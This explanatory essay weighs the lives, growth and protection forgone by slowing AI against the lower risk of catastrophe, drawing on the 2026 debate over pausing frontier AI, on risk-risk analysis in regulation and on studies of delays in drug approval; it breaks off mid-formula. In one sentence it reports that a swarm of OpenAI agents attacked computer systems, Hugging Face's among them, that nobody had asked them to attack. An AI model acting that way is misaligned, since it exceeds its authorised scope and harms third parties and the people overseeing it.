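# The cost of slowing AI: lives, growth and protection forgone, weighed against lower catastrophe risk

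## What is being weighed when AI is slowed

Slowing AI means postponing more capable AI, either by pausing development or by letting it continue at a lower pace. Governments could impose a delay, or developers could agree on one or adopt one alone. Most people who favour a delay want time to make the systems safe. They fear a catastrophe, by which they usually mean human extinction or something equally irreversible, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI. People who oppose a delay point to benefits that AI might otherwise bring sooner, such as treatments for diseases, higher incomes and better defences against other dangers. If a delay postpones a cure, some patients will die whom the cure would have saved.

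One person can hold both concerns. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In the same essay, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

### The balance

Whether a particular delay is worth having depends on a sum:

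net benefit of a delay = (fall in catastrophe probability × what a catastrophe destroys) + ancillary benefits − lives and health forgone − income forgone − protection forgone − risks the slowdown creates

The first term is an expected value, a loss multiplied by its chance of happening. Suppose, for illustration, that a two-year delay lowers the chance of human extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent. With about eight billion people alive, that avoids 80 million expected deaths, although in fact either everyone dies or nobody does. If the delay lowers the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it avoids 8 million. The result therefore depends heavily on how much a delay reduces the risk, which is very hard to estimate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of slowed AI development, notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety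 research removes.

Ancillary benefits are good side effects of slowing AI, such as more time for public debate about how to use the technology. The three forgone terms cover what AI would have brought sooner: lives saved and illnesses cured, higher incomes, and protection against dangers other than AI, such as pandemics or cyberattacks. The last term covers harm that the delay itself causes, for instance by letting a less careful rival take the lead. Regulatory scholars call such harms countervailing risks, to distinguish them from the target risk that a policy is meant to reduce.

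A vaccine that AI would have designed against a new pandemic can be listed under health or protection, but listing it under both counts it twice. Postponed benefits also need to be distinguished from lost ones. Someone whose pay rise comes a year late loses a year of the extra pay but still gets the rise, while someone who dies waiting for a drug loses everything it would have given them. How much a slowdown lowers the probability of catastrophe depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because that year's models were too weak to teach safety researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He thinks the same number of months would be far more useful now.

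### The concepts behind the sum

In a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst lists everything a decision changes, compared with what would otherwise have happened, expresses each change in a common unit, and adds up the gains and losses. If a guardrail costs $2 million and prevents injuries valued at $3 million, its net benefit is $1 million.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) base their case for regulating AI on the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone measures to prevent serious or irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. The principle gives states a reason to act without a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe. But it does not by itself determine how many cures or how much income to give up, so anyone choosing between a short delay and a long one still has to weigh those losses, in some form,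 against the reduction in risk.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. If a company uses 30 of its 100 chips for safety tests, the opportunity cost of the tests is the value of what those 30 chips would otherwise have produced, even if the company owns them outright. The lives, growth and protection forgone by slowing AI are all opportunity costs.

Some of the costs and benefits are counted in lives and others in money, so analysts need an exchange rate, usually the value of a statistical life. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. Because this figure is based on what people pay to avoid small risks, it is of little help in estimating what they would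 pay to escape a 10 percent chance of death, the size of risk many people have in mind when they talk about AI.

A count of deaths treats an 85-year-old and a child alike. The quality-adjusted life year is a finer unit. It multiplies each year of life by a weight between 0 and 1 for the person's health, so two years at a weight of 0.5 count as much as one year in full health. The philosopher Nick Bostrom likens building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he extends the scale upward by letting a year of life after a successful transition to superintelligence count twice as much as a year now.

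The discount rate is the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less than earlier ones. At 3 percent a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, $100 of benefit in ten years counts as about $74 today. Discounting makes distant gains from AI count for less, but it also counts delay as a loss. At the same rate, a $100 benefit available today is worth about $3 less if it arrives a year later.

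Hazard is the chance per unit of time that something bad happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year. The monthly hazards add up to 0.12, so the chance of disaster within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the disaster can happen only once. The same arithmetic applies to a person's ordinary risk of dying, so models of AI delay can compare the two risks.

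Finally, the analyst has to decide whose gains and losses to count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts those of people who may or may not come to exist. If a couple is deciding whether to have a child who would enjoy 80 good years, the impersonal view counts those years as part of what is at stake and the person-affecting view does not. In the case of extinction, the impersonal view counts the loss of all future generations as well as the loss to the roughly eight billion people now alive, while the person-affecting view counts only the latter.

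### What a slowdown can consist of

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that each choose a development speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing). This is a useful way to picture the options, but it leaves out which activity slows down, and what people forgo depends mostly on that.

In a pause in training, developers stop making stronger models but go on selling the ones they have. Users keep their existing services but go without the next generation of models, and any discoveries it would have made possible, for as long as the pause lasts. In the short run they may gain. The first option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a temporary pause that a government could enforce by making companies use all their compute (chips and the data centres that run them) to serve users. Gan also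 studies a variant in which the freed compute goes into safety research and customers keep the share they had.

In a pause before deployment, a finished model waits for release. The loss is easier to estimate here because the system exists and its abilities are at least partly known. Something close to this happened in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities to be similar. Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom prefers this kind of pause, with fast development followed by a brief wait before full deployment. But unless the rule also covers internal use, the company can spend the wait using the new model to build an even stronger one.

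A cap on pace lets development continue within a limit. Gan describes three such limits from the AI Futures Project: minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research, and a maximum risk of existential catastrophe, for example 1 percent per company per month. Who bears the burden depends on the rule. Gan's scenario starts with a company that devotes 50 percent of its compute to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Minimum shares of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research would leave 5 percent for capability research, so customers would get much more of the current models but wait much longer for better ones. If a regulator instead moved compute from customers to safety research and left capability research alone, advanced AI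 would arrive on schedule, but customers would get less service until then.

A regulator who fixes the permitted level of risk cannot know in advance how long the delay will be, because that depends on how quickly safety research succeeds. Fixing the allocation of compute instead makes the timing predictable but leaves the level of risk uncertain. Under either policy, the regulator has to weigh the delay against the reduction in risk without knowing the size of both.

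Governments could write any of these rules into a treaty binding several countries. Its main attraction is that a country that slows down would not simply hand its lead to a rival. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a milder kind of coordination, among companies. A developer whose model fails tests for dangerous abilities would pause certain work, and the others would do the same once notified. If models keep passing, nobody forgoes anything beyond the cost of the tests. The strictest measure is a ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligence as almost certain doom, want a global treaty banning it indefinitely, and the AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures on a 2025 open letter for a moratorium on superintelligence. While a ban holds, people forgo everything that superintelligence would have brought.

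### The dispute of 2026

In March 2023 the signatories of a well-known open letter asked for six months without further development, but Druzin and colleagues note that no pause followed. In 2026 AI companies' own staff and chief executives took up the cause. In June Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI held that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace.

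In late July employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (the frontier being the most capable models at any given time). The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning development in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They wanted a way to slow development to be available but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, did not ask for a stop or a pause. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), a company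 might want a way to slow everyone because none can risk slowing down alone.

Amodei went further in his September essay and argued for an actual slowdown. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's. He thought that "even an extra year or two" for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination. Fudenberg and Koh list Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among those who soon voiced support. They also note that critics suspected government intervention would mainly protect the profits of the leading firms.

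President Trump rejected the CEOs' call for a slowdown within two days. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports his view that whoever wins with AI wins, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes the refusal to rivalry with China. He therefore disputes the risk that a slowdown is meant to reduce and gives great weight to competition with China. The Associated Press reported that at the end of September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. He did agree on voluntary safety standards with the heads of leading technology companies, and the companies accepted dates for them at a White House meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*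 (2026) lists an external auditor by the end of 2026 and minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. None of the milestones it lists limits the speed of development.

Public opinion leans toward slowing AI, at least on the general question. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) cites an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults from late September, in which 64 percent said that AI was developing too quickly. Such a question doesn't specify what slowing would sacrifice, so the answers reveal little about how much people would give up for it. Congress may still become more active. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects for legislation to change when Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027.

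Meanwhile two companies slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes as "a real competitive cost". Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continue and that the company will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day period after training in which its staff may not use a new frontier model to make the next one more capable, which partly closes the gap left by pausing only releases. Neither company stopped releasing products. According to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), Anthropic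 released new frontier models in November, the month it announced the delay. Because its rivals carry on, a six-week delay at one company probably postpones the frontier as a whole by less than six weeks, which reduces both the benefits forgone and the risk avoided.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop it first, its benefits are great, and he believes careful developers can build it safely. He instead wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successor. In OpenAI's statement, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, to be loosened as safety techniques improve.

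Some critics think this is far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that good practice can make the risks very small. If Amodei is right, a modest delay provides most of the available safety, but if he is wrong, the months he proposes may sacrifice little and achieve little.

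## How regulators weigh one risk against another

Government agencies have long had to deal with safety measures that cause harm of their own. A ban on one chemical can push manufacturers toward a worse one, and a device that protects most people can injure a few. In *The Strategy of Social Regulation* (1981), the economist Lester Lave proposed that analysts list the direct and indirect effects of a rule, and quantify as many as they could, before an agency chose between alternatives. One of his examples was sodium nitrite, a preservative that can cause cancer but also prevents botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning. The cancer risk is a good reason to ban it, but a regulator who considers both diseases has to compare the number of cancers a ban would prevent with the number of botulism cases it would cause.

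Lave called this risk-risk analysis. Graham and Wiener (1995) developed it further in *Risk vs. Risk*, with case studies ranging from hormone therapy to the recycling of lead batteries. They also introduced the distinction between target risks and countervailing risks.

### The steps of a comparison

An analyst first names the target risk and then asks what else will change once people respond to the policy. When airport security was tightened after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the target risk was another attack on an airliner, and the countervailing risk was more road deaths. Abdukadirov (2013), in *The Unintended Consequences of Safety Regulation*, written for a market-oriented research centre, reports that the extra screening led 6 percent of passengers to drive instead of fly, although driving is 8.9 times as deadly per mile. He attributes more than 100 road deaths in the last quarter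 of 2002 to the added hassle of flying.

To compare two risks, Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener, in *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM* (2026), consider probability, severity, timing, uncertainty, who bears each risk, and how people value it. The airport risks differ in nearly all these ways. The road deaths start almost immediately, come a few at a time, and happen at a rate that statisticians can estimate. An attack is unlikely in any given month, but it could kill thousands of people in a day, and nobody knows its probability well.

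When a probability is this uncertain, an analyst can still calculate how high it would have to be for a measure to save more lives than it takes. Suppose the extra road deaths had continued at 400 a year. The attacks of September 11 killed nearly 3,000 people, so the screening would have had to prevent an attack of that size about once every seven or eight years to outweigh the road deaths. This gives people who disagree about the screening a specific number to debate, though it doesn't settle whether the screening was worthwhile.

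The last step is to look for an option that lowers both risks. Faster airport screening of the same quality would do this by keeping the protection against attacks while giving travellers less reason to drive.

A decision to delay AI involves a similar trade-off. The delay is meant to reduce the risk of a rare event of enormous size and unknown probability, while the losses it causes are spread over many people. The timing is different, though. If a two-year delay starting in 2027 postpones a cure from 2035 to 2037, the patients who die for lack of it will die around 2036, long after the delay has ended. An analyst who counted only the deaths during the delay would miss them.

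The choice of options matters as much as the choice of risks. Borsuk, Wiener and a colleague discuss proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Critics complain that risk-risk analysis compares reflecting sunlight with letting warming continue, which makes reflecting sunlight look better than it is. The three reply that a proper analysis also includes emission cuts, carbon dioxide removal, adaptation and combinations of these. Wiener helped create the method he is defending, and actual analyses may be narrower than he recommends. But considering a wider range of options is clearly right for AI too. Comparing only an indefinite ban with an unrestricted race leaves out compute limits, short waits before deployment and most of the other policies that people are proposing.

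### Four kinds of countervailing risk

Graham and Wiener classify countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | Risk offset | Risk substitution |
| **Different people** | Risk transfer | Risk transformation |

In a risk offset, reducing a danger from one source exposes people to the same danger from another. When the US government banned cyclamates, a group of artificial sweeteners, because they might cause cancer, consumers turned to saccharin, which researchers then linked to cancer in rats. US health authorities took saccharin off their list of suspected carcinogens in 2000, so the risk from saccharin was probably smaller than people feared. A risk offset would occur in AI if a careful company paused while a less careful one built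 the same system. Everyone would still face the danger of losing control of AI, perhaps to a greater degree.

In a risk substitution, the same people exchange one kind of harm for another. Manufacturers once treated children's pyjamas with a flame retardant called Tris, which protected the children from burns but raised their risk of certain cancers. Delaying AI might likewise lower everyone's risk from it but leave them without an AI-designed vaccine in a pandemic. Regulatory scholars often count such a loss as a countervailing risk rather than as protection forgone.

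A risk transfer moves the same harm to other people. Recycling lead batteries can shift lead poisoning onto workers at lead smelters and families living nearby. The same could happen if a regulator delayed the public release of a model that finds flaws in software but let large banks use it to protect themselves. Criminals who found the banks harder to break into might turn to small hospitals.

In a risk transformation, both the harm and the victims change. Stricter fuel economy standards reduce the harm from exhaust fumes, but they also encourage people to buy smaller cars, which can lead to more deaths in crashes. The people who breathe the fumes overlap with the people in the crashes. The people harmed by a delay to AI also overlap with those it protects, but only in part. If a delay postpones a cancer drug from 2030 to 2032 and makes the arrival of superintelligence in 2035 safer, the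 patients who die in 2031 for lack of the drug will not benefit from the added safety.

The calculation gets harder from the first type to the last. With an offset, the analyst can subtract one risk from the other. With a substitution, the analyst must decide how to weigh different harms, such as burns and cancers, against each other. A transfer raises a question of fairness, because a policy can leave the total risk unchanged while moving it onto people who had no say. A transformation raises both problems.

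### The risk protection frontier

In economics, a production possibility frontier is a curve showing the combinations of goods, such as guns and butter, that a society can produce if it wastes nothing. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) applies the same kind of curve to safety, an approach Wiener and Graham had devised earlier. One axis measures protection against the target risk, and the other protection against the countervailing risk. The curve shows the best combinations society can achieve with its resources and technology.

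His example is the car airbag. Between their introduction in the 1980s and a 1997 federal rule, driver-side airbags saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, or about 79 lives saved for each driver killed. Passenger-side airbags saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or only about five lives saved for each child killed.

If engineers make airbags inflate less forcefully, or mechanics disconnect them, airbags will kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. Either change is a move along the frontier, where society gives up some protection against one risk to gain protection against the other. Suppose, for illustration, that weaker passenger airbags had saved 130 people instead of 164 and killed 12 children instead of 32. Net lives saved would have fallen from 132 to 118. But if each child would have lived another 70 years and each adult another 40, the weaker airbags would have saved 1,400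 years of children's lives and lost 1,360 years of adults' lives. The weaker design saves fewer lives but slightly more years of life, so the best point on the frontier depends on which of the two regulators count.

A "smart" airbag, which adjusts to the person in the seat, could kill fewer children and save more adults. Wiener calls such options "risk-superior" because they shift the whole frontier outward. Until they are invented, regulators must choose a point on the existing frontier. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, did so in 1997 when it allowed carmakers to fit less forceful airbags.

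The agency could have seen the problem earlier. Abdukadirov writes that it had no reliable data from real accidents when it wrote its original 1984 rule, and relied on engineering judgement and crash tests with a dummy the size of an adult man. Those tests could not have revealed a danger to children. He reports that later researchers estimated that airbags reduced deaths among adults by 24 percent and increased them among children under ten by 34 percent.

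For AI, one axis might be protection against an AI catastrophe and the other protection against disease. Lengthening a pause moves society along the curve. Safety research methods that achieve more in the same number of months would push the curve outward. Society could also end up inside the curve. If companies stop training new models for six months and nobody uses the time for safety work, people wait longer for treatments and gain very little protection against catastrophe.

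Wiener argues from cases like the airbag that regulators should make the reduction in the target risk exceed the increase in countervailing risks by as much as possible. He rejects the maxim "do no harm", which would have led regulators to remove passenger airbags because they killed 32 children, losing 132 lives on balance. He also rejects "ignore side effects", which would have led them to leave the airbags as they were and never look for a better design. Because analysis takes time and money, he adds that regulators should minimise the combined cost of studying side effects and of the errors they make by not studying them. How much study is worthwhile depends on the stakes and on how much is lost by waiting.

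Whether a side effect is acceptable depends on the benefit of the treatment. A patient with a brain tumour may reasonably accept very dangerous surgery, but even mild nausea may be unacceptable in a headache remedy. Similarly, a delay to AI that led to a million deaths would be indefensible if it prevented nothing, but well worth it if it prevented a likely extinction.

Wiener also objects to overestimating a target risk in order to be "better safe than sorry". If stricter regulation creates dangers of its own, an exaggerated estimate can lead regulators to increase the total risk. The same problem arises when people round up the probability of an AI catastrophe to be cautious, or when they rely on the most optimistic forecast of AI's medical benefits to claim that every month of delay causes many deaths.

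He thinks that risk regulation over the preceding decades almost certainly did more good than harm, and he doesn't conclude that regulators should do less. He also warns that some claimed side effects are exaggerated. For instance, workers who remove asbestos risk injury, but they would also face some risk in other jobs, so only the extra risk counts against the removal.

### Side effects in court

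Wiener argues that regulators overlook these side effects mainly because different institutions are responsible for different dangers. He compares them to hospital specialists who fail to tell one another about a patient's allergies. Sunstein (1996), in *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, describes the same problem in government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make nuclear power safer and more expensive, which encourages utilities to burn more coal, but the Environmental Protection Agency is responsible for the resulting air pollution. Similarly, an agency set up only to prevent AI disasters could delay new cancer treatments without being responsible for the patients who need them.

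Sunstein, a legal scholar, proposes that courts let agencies consider the risks a regulation would increase as well as those it would reduce, unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. He also proposes that judges overturn decisions that increase risk overall, and that Congress add a duty to minimise net risk to the statute that governs how agencies make rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House unit, would coordinate agencies so that one doesn't undo another's work.

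He starts from the goal of minimising expected deaths, but qualifies it. People also care whether a risk is involuntary, especially dreaded, fairly distributed, a threat to future generations or potentially catastrophic. He considers these concerns reasonable, even though they lead to different conclusions from those experts would reach by adding up deaths. If he is right, an expected death from an AI catastrophe could count for more than one from a late cure. That doesn't settle how much more, and an analyst who chose a large enough multiplier could justify almost any delay.

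The best-known court case about such tradeoffs concerned asbestos, a fibre that causes cancer when people inhale it. In 1989 the EPA banned most products that contained it. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because it found that the agency had not properly weighed the dangers of substitutes. Asbestos was an excellent lining for brake pads, for example, so brakes without it might lead to more fatal accidents. The court also found that the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate.

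The ruling forced regulators to take substitutes seriously, but it also delayed protection. The EPA did not ban chrysotile, the last form of asbestos that American companies still imported, until 2024, after Congress had rewritten the law. A demand for fuller analysis delays action, and the target risk continues in the meantime.

A second case, over ground-level ozone, ended differently. The gas damages people's lungs, but it also blocks some of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. When the EPA tightened its ozone limit, it argued that the Clean Air Act did not allow it to consider the lost shielding. In 1999 an appeals court disagreed. Judge Stephen Williams found it "bizarre" that a health statute would make the agency look at only half of a substance's effects. The EPA then studied the question, concluded in 2001 that the extra cancers and cataracts were negligible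 compared with the health benefits of cleaner air, and kept the tighter limit. Some economists thought it had given the evidence too little weight.

### Counting the good side effects

Regulation can also have unintended benefits. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) gives several examples. Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, meant to clean the air, also greatly reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Towns that build wetlands to treat their sewage also create habitat for wildlife. Limits on sulphur dioxide encourage power companies to switch from coal to natural gas, which lowers their carbon dioxide emissions.

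Rascoff and Revesz argue that users of risk-risk analysis look for a rule's harmful side effects and ignore its beneficial ones, so their conclusions lean against regulation. If a rule prevents 20 deaths from the risk it targets, causes 30 deaths of another kind and prevents 50 others as a side effect, an analyst who leaves out those 50 will report a net loss of 10 lives instead of a net gain of 40.

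They trace this one-sidedness to the method's history. It gained influence in the United States during two periods of hostility to regulation, the Reagan presidency and the Republican Congress elected in 1994. It also let opponents of a rule bring up its costs when a statute prohibited the agency from considering them, for example by arguing that expensive rules make people poorer and therefore less healthy. Wiener keeps deaths from lost income separate from countervailing risks, since they are the cost of a rule expressed in lives. Rascoff and Revesz see less of a difference. For the sum used here, Wiener's separation is safer, because including both the lost income and all the harm it does would count some of the loss twice.

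As a remedy, Rascoff and Revesz propose ancillary benefit analysis, in which agencies look for good side effects as hard as they look for bad ones. Agencies would not have to trace effects indefinitely, but they would have to apply the same cutoff to risks and benefits. An agency that excludes a countervailing risk as too remote, for example, should also exclude equally remote benefits.

Graham and Wiener expected good side effects to be rarer than bad ones. They argued that organised groups press regulators to remove a danger, and that regulators have little reason to notice if it shifts to people who are not represented. No similar pressure produces accidental benefits. If officials foresaw such benefits, they would either seek support from the people who stood to gain or trim the policy to avoid benefiting them without getting anything in return.

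Rascoff and Revesz find this unconvincing, with good reason. Absent victims can only explain risks that move to other people, which are two of the four types. Industry and public interest groups usually compete for a regulator's attention, so fewer victims go unheard than the explanation implies. A group that wants a rule also has a strong incentive to look for accidental beneficiaries, because they make useful allies. And officials often can't remove a side benefit. Switching from coal to gas to cut sulphur dioxide also cuts carbon dioxide, for example, and there's no obvious way to avoid that.

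Abdukadirov agrees that rules can have good side effects, but says that agencies already count them to strengthen the case for their rules and have strong incentives to overlook the bad ones. Both complaints could be true if agencies overstate the case for their own rules and outside reviewers understate it. The argument also spread to how the precautionary principle handles tradeoffs between risks, with Hansen and Tickner (2008) responding to Graham and Wiener in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective*.

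Supporters of delaying AI tend to mention that it gives the public time to debate the technology, while opponents tend to mention that it gives rivals time to catch up. Other side effects are less familiar, such as the extra service that customers would get under the minimum compute shares in Gan's scenario. The same cut-off for which side effects to count has to apply to both sides. The claim that a delay leads to more debate and then to wiser laws involves about as many causal steps as the claim that a delay leads to a stronger rival and then to a war, so an analyst who accepts one without evidence has no grounds for rejecting the other.

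### What American agencies must do

Circular A-4, issued by the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out how federal agencies should analyse their major regulations. Under the original 2003 version, agencies must look beyond direct costs and benefits for important ancillary benefits and countervailing risks. OMB gives the example of fuel economy standards for light trucks, which may reduce emissions from refineries but may also make the trucks less safe. Agencies should quantify both kinds of side effect where they can, and apply the same standards of evidence to them as to direct effects. They need not formally analyse minor or highly speculative effects, and should give priority to effects that could change which option comes out best.

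A year after Rascoff and Revesz published their criticism, the official guidance treated good and bad side effects alike, at least on paper. Graham himself ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs at the time.

OMB (2023) substantially revised the circular in November 2023. Cordes (2026), who reviewed a draft, thought research had advanced enough by 2023 to justify a substantial update. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. At the end of January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text. Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that, oddly, a similar revision of Circular A-94, which covers federal spending, remained in place. Judging by published commentary, agencies must still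 follow the 2003 version of A-4 in late 2026.

The circular applies only to rules that agencies write, so companies that pause on their own or sign a voluntary accord at the White House do not have to estimate anything. But if an agency ordered developers to wait 90 days before using a new model for AI research, its analysts would normally have to list the good and bad side effects of the wait. The circular lets them skip "highly speculative" effects, which could include the cures that AI might produce and the lead that a rival might gain. An AI catastrophe is speculative too, but the agency would have to estimate it anyway because it is the target risk. Its analysts could therefore tilt the result heavily toward delay just by dismissing the other effects as speculation.

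## Deaths from delay: drug approval and self-driving cars

The benefits lost to delay are less speculative when the product already exists and people are waiting for it, as with new medicines and self-driving cars. Researchers in both fields have estimated the harm from waiting, using far better data than anyone has about advanced AI.

### The two errors of a gatekeeper

An agency that approves products can make two kinds of mistake. It can approve something harmful or useless (a Type I error) or hold back something good (a Type II error). Reducing one usually increases the other. An agency that rejected every drug would never approve a bad one, but nobody would get a new treatment. Approving a good drug late is a milder form of the second error, because patients go without it only until the approval.

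When a regulator approves a harmful drug, doctors can often identify the victims. In 1961 and 1962 Americans read about European mothers who had taken the sedative thalidomide and given birth to deformed babies. The victims of a delay in approving a good drug are much harder to find. Suppose that 50,000 people a year catch a disease that kills 10 percent of them, and that a new drug would cut the death rate to 8 percent. If the drug arrives a year late, 1,000 people die who would have lived. But 5,000 patients die that year, and nobody can tell which 1,000 the drug would have saved. Their families have no particular reason to blame the regulator, so regulators hear much more about drugs they should have stopped than about drugs they should have approved sooner.

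To count the second group at all, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without the delay.

### What the 1962 drug law cost

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept thalidomide off the American market under existing law, although some doctors had received it for experimental use. The scandal still helped push a stricter law through Congress in 1962. Until then, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. The new law also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people.

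Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure whether patients gained from the law. He first counted drugs with a new active ingredient. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out whether the number would have fallen anyway, he fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962, using the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the entire shortfall of about 25 a year to the law.

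A comparison with Britain provides a rough check on Peltzman's estimate. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British companies in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971, a relative fall of 54 percent. Peltzman's equation implies a fall of about two thirds for the later period. He argued that the comparison understates the effect because British companies also developed fewer drugs when American approval became expensive.

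A drop in new drugs would benefit buyers if the missing drugs were worthless, so Peltzman estimated the consumer surplus from new drugs, which is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. Scaled to the 1970 drug market, one year's new drugs gave buyers about $52 million of surplus a year before the law and about $10 million after it. The $42 million loss recurs each year that people would have used the missing drugs, so he valued it at $420 million, using a 10 percent discount rate.

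He weighed this against the money the law saved people from wasting. If exaggerated advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors saw them fail. But the drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had an average market share of 8.3 percent after both one year and four. He estimated from the slight fall in their prices that people wasted only $0.4 million on them in the first year.

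He also read the American Medical Association's drug evaluations as pessimistically as he could, classing 16 of 80 drugs from before the law and 9 of 94 from after it as ineffective or poor value. That put the waste at about $17 million a year before the law and $3 million after it, a reduction still well below the surplus lost. His final estimate was a net loss of $300 to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

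Peltzman concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same data. The law reduced waste only by reducing the number of drugs, good and bad alike. A pause in AI could likewise hold back useful systems as much as dangerous ones.

The weakest part of the study is the assumption that users discover a drug's value by experience. Many patients recover without treatment, so a useless drug can look effective for years, and steady sales are poor evidence that it works. Peltzman found that the 16 doubtful drugs lost about 13 percent of their market share each year, which suggests that doctors learned something. But the fall in new drugs is better established than the dollar value he put on it, and he warned against taking the figures too literally. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the study in the same journal. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later working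 paper, applies his approach to more recent policies and estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

Peltzman's 1973 study valued better sleeping pills and better heart drugs in the same way, by what people would pay for them, and did not estimate deaths. He analysed unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs separately, and reported that including them made the net loss larger. Yet Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile, described the $300 to $400 million as the cost of "sickness and death that could have been prevented". *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an advocacy page, cites the study as part of its evidence that the FDA "kills and harms, on net". People who quote a death toll from delay should cite a study that estimates deaths.

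### A pass mark for each disease

The FDA usually wants a new drug to pass a statistical test that a useless drug would pass only 2.5 percent of the time. It applies much the same standard whether the disease is mild or fatal. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which standard would do the least total harm for different diseases. The best test would let a useless drug through 23.9 to 27.8 percent of the time for pancreatic cancer, but only 1.2 to 1.5 percent of the time for prostate cancer.

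Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the calculation in an earlier working paper. They assume that a drug is equally likely to work or to be useless with side effects. The expected harm per patient is then:

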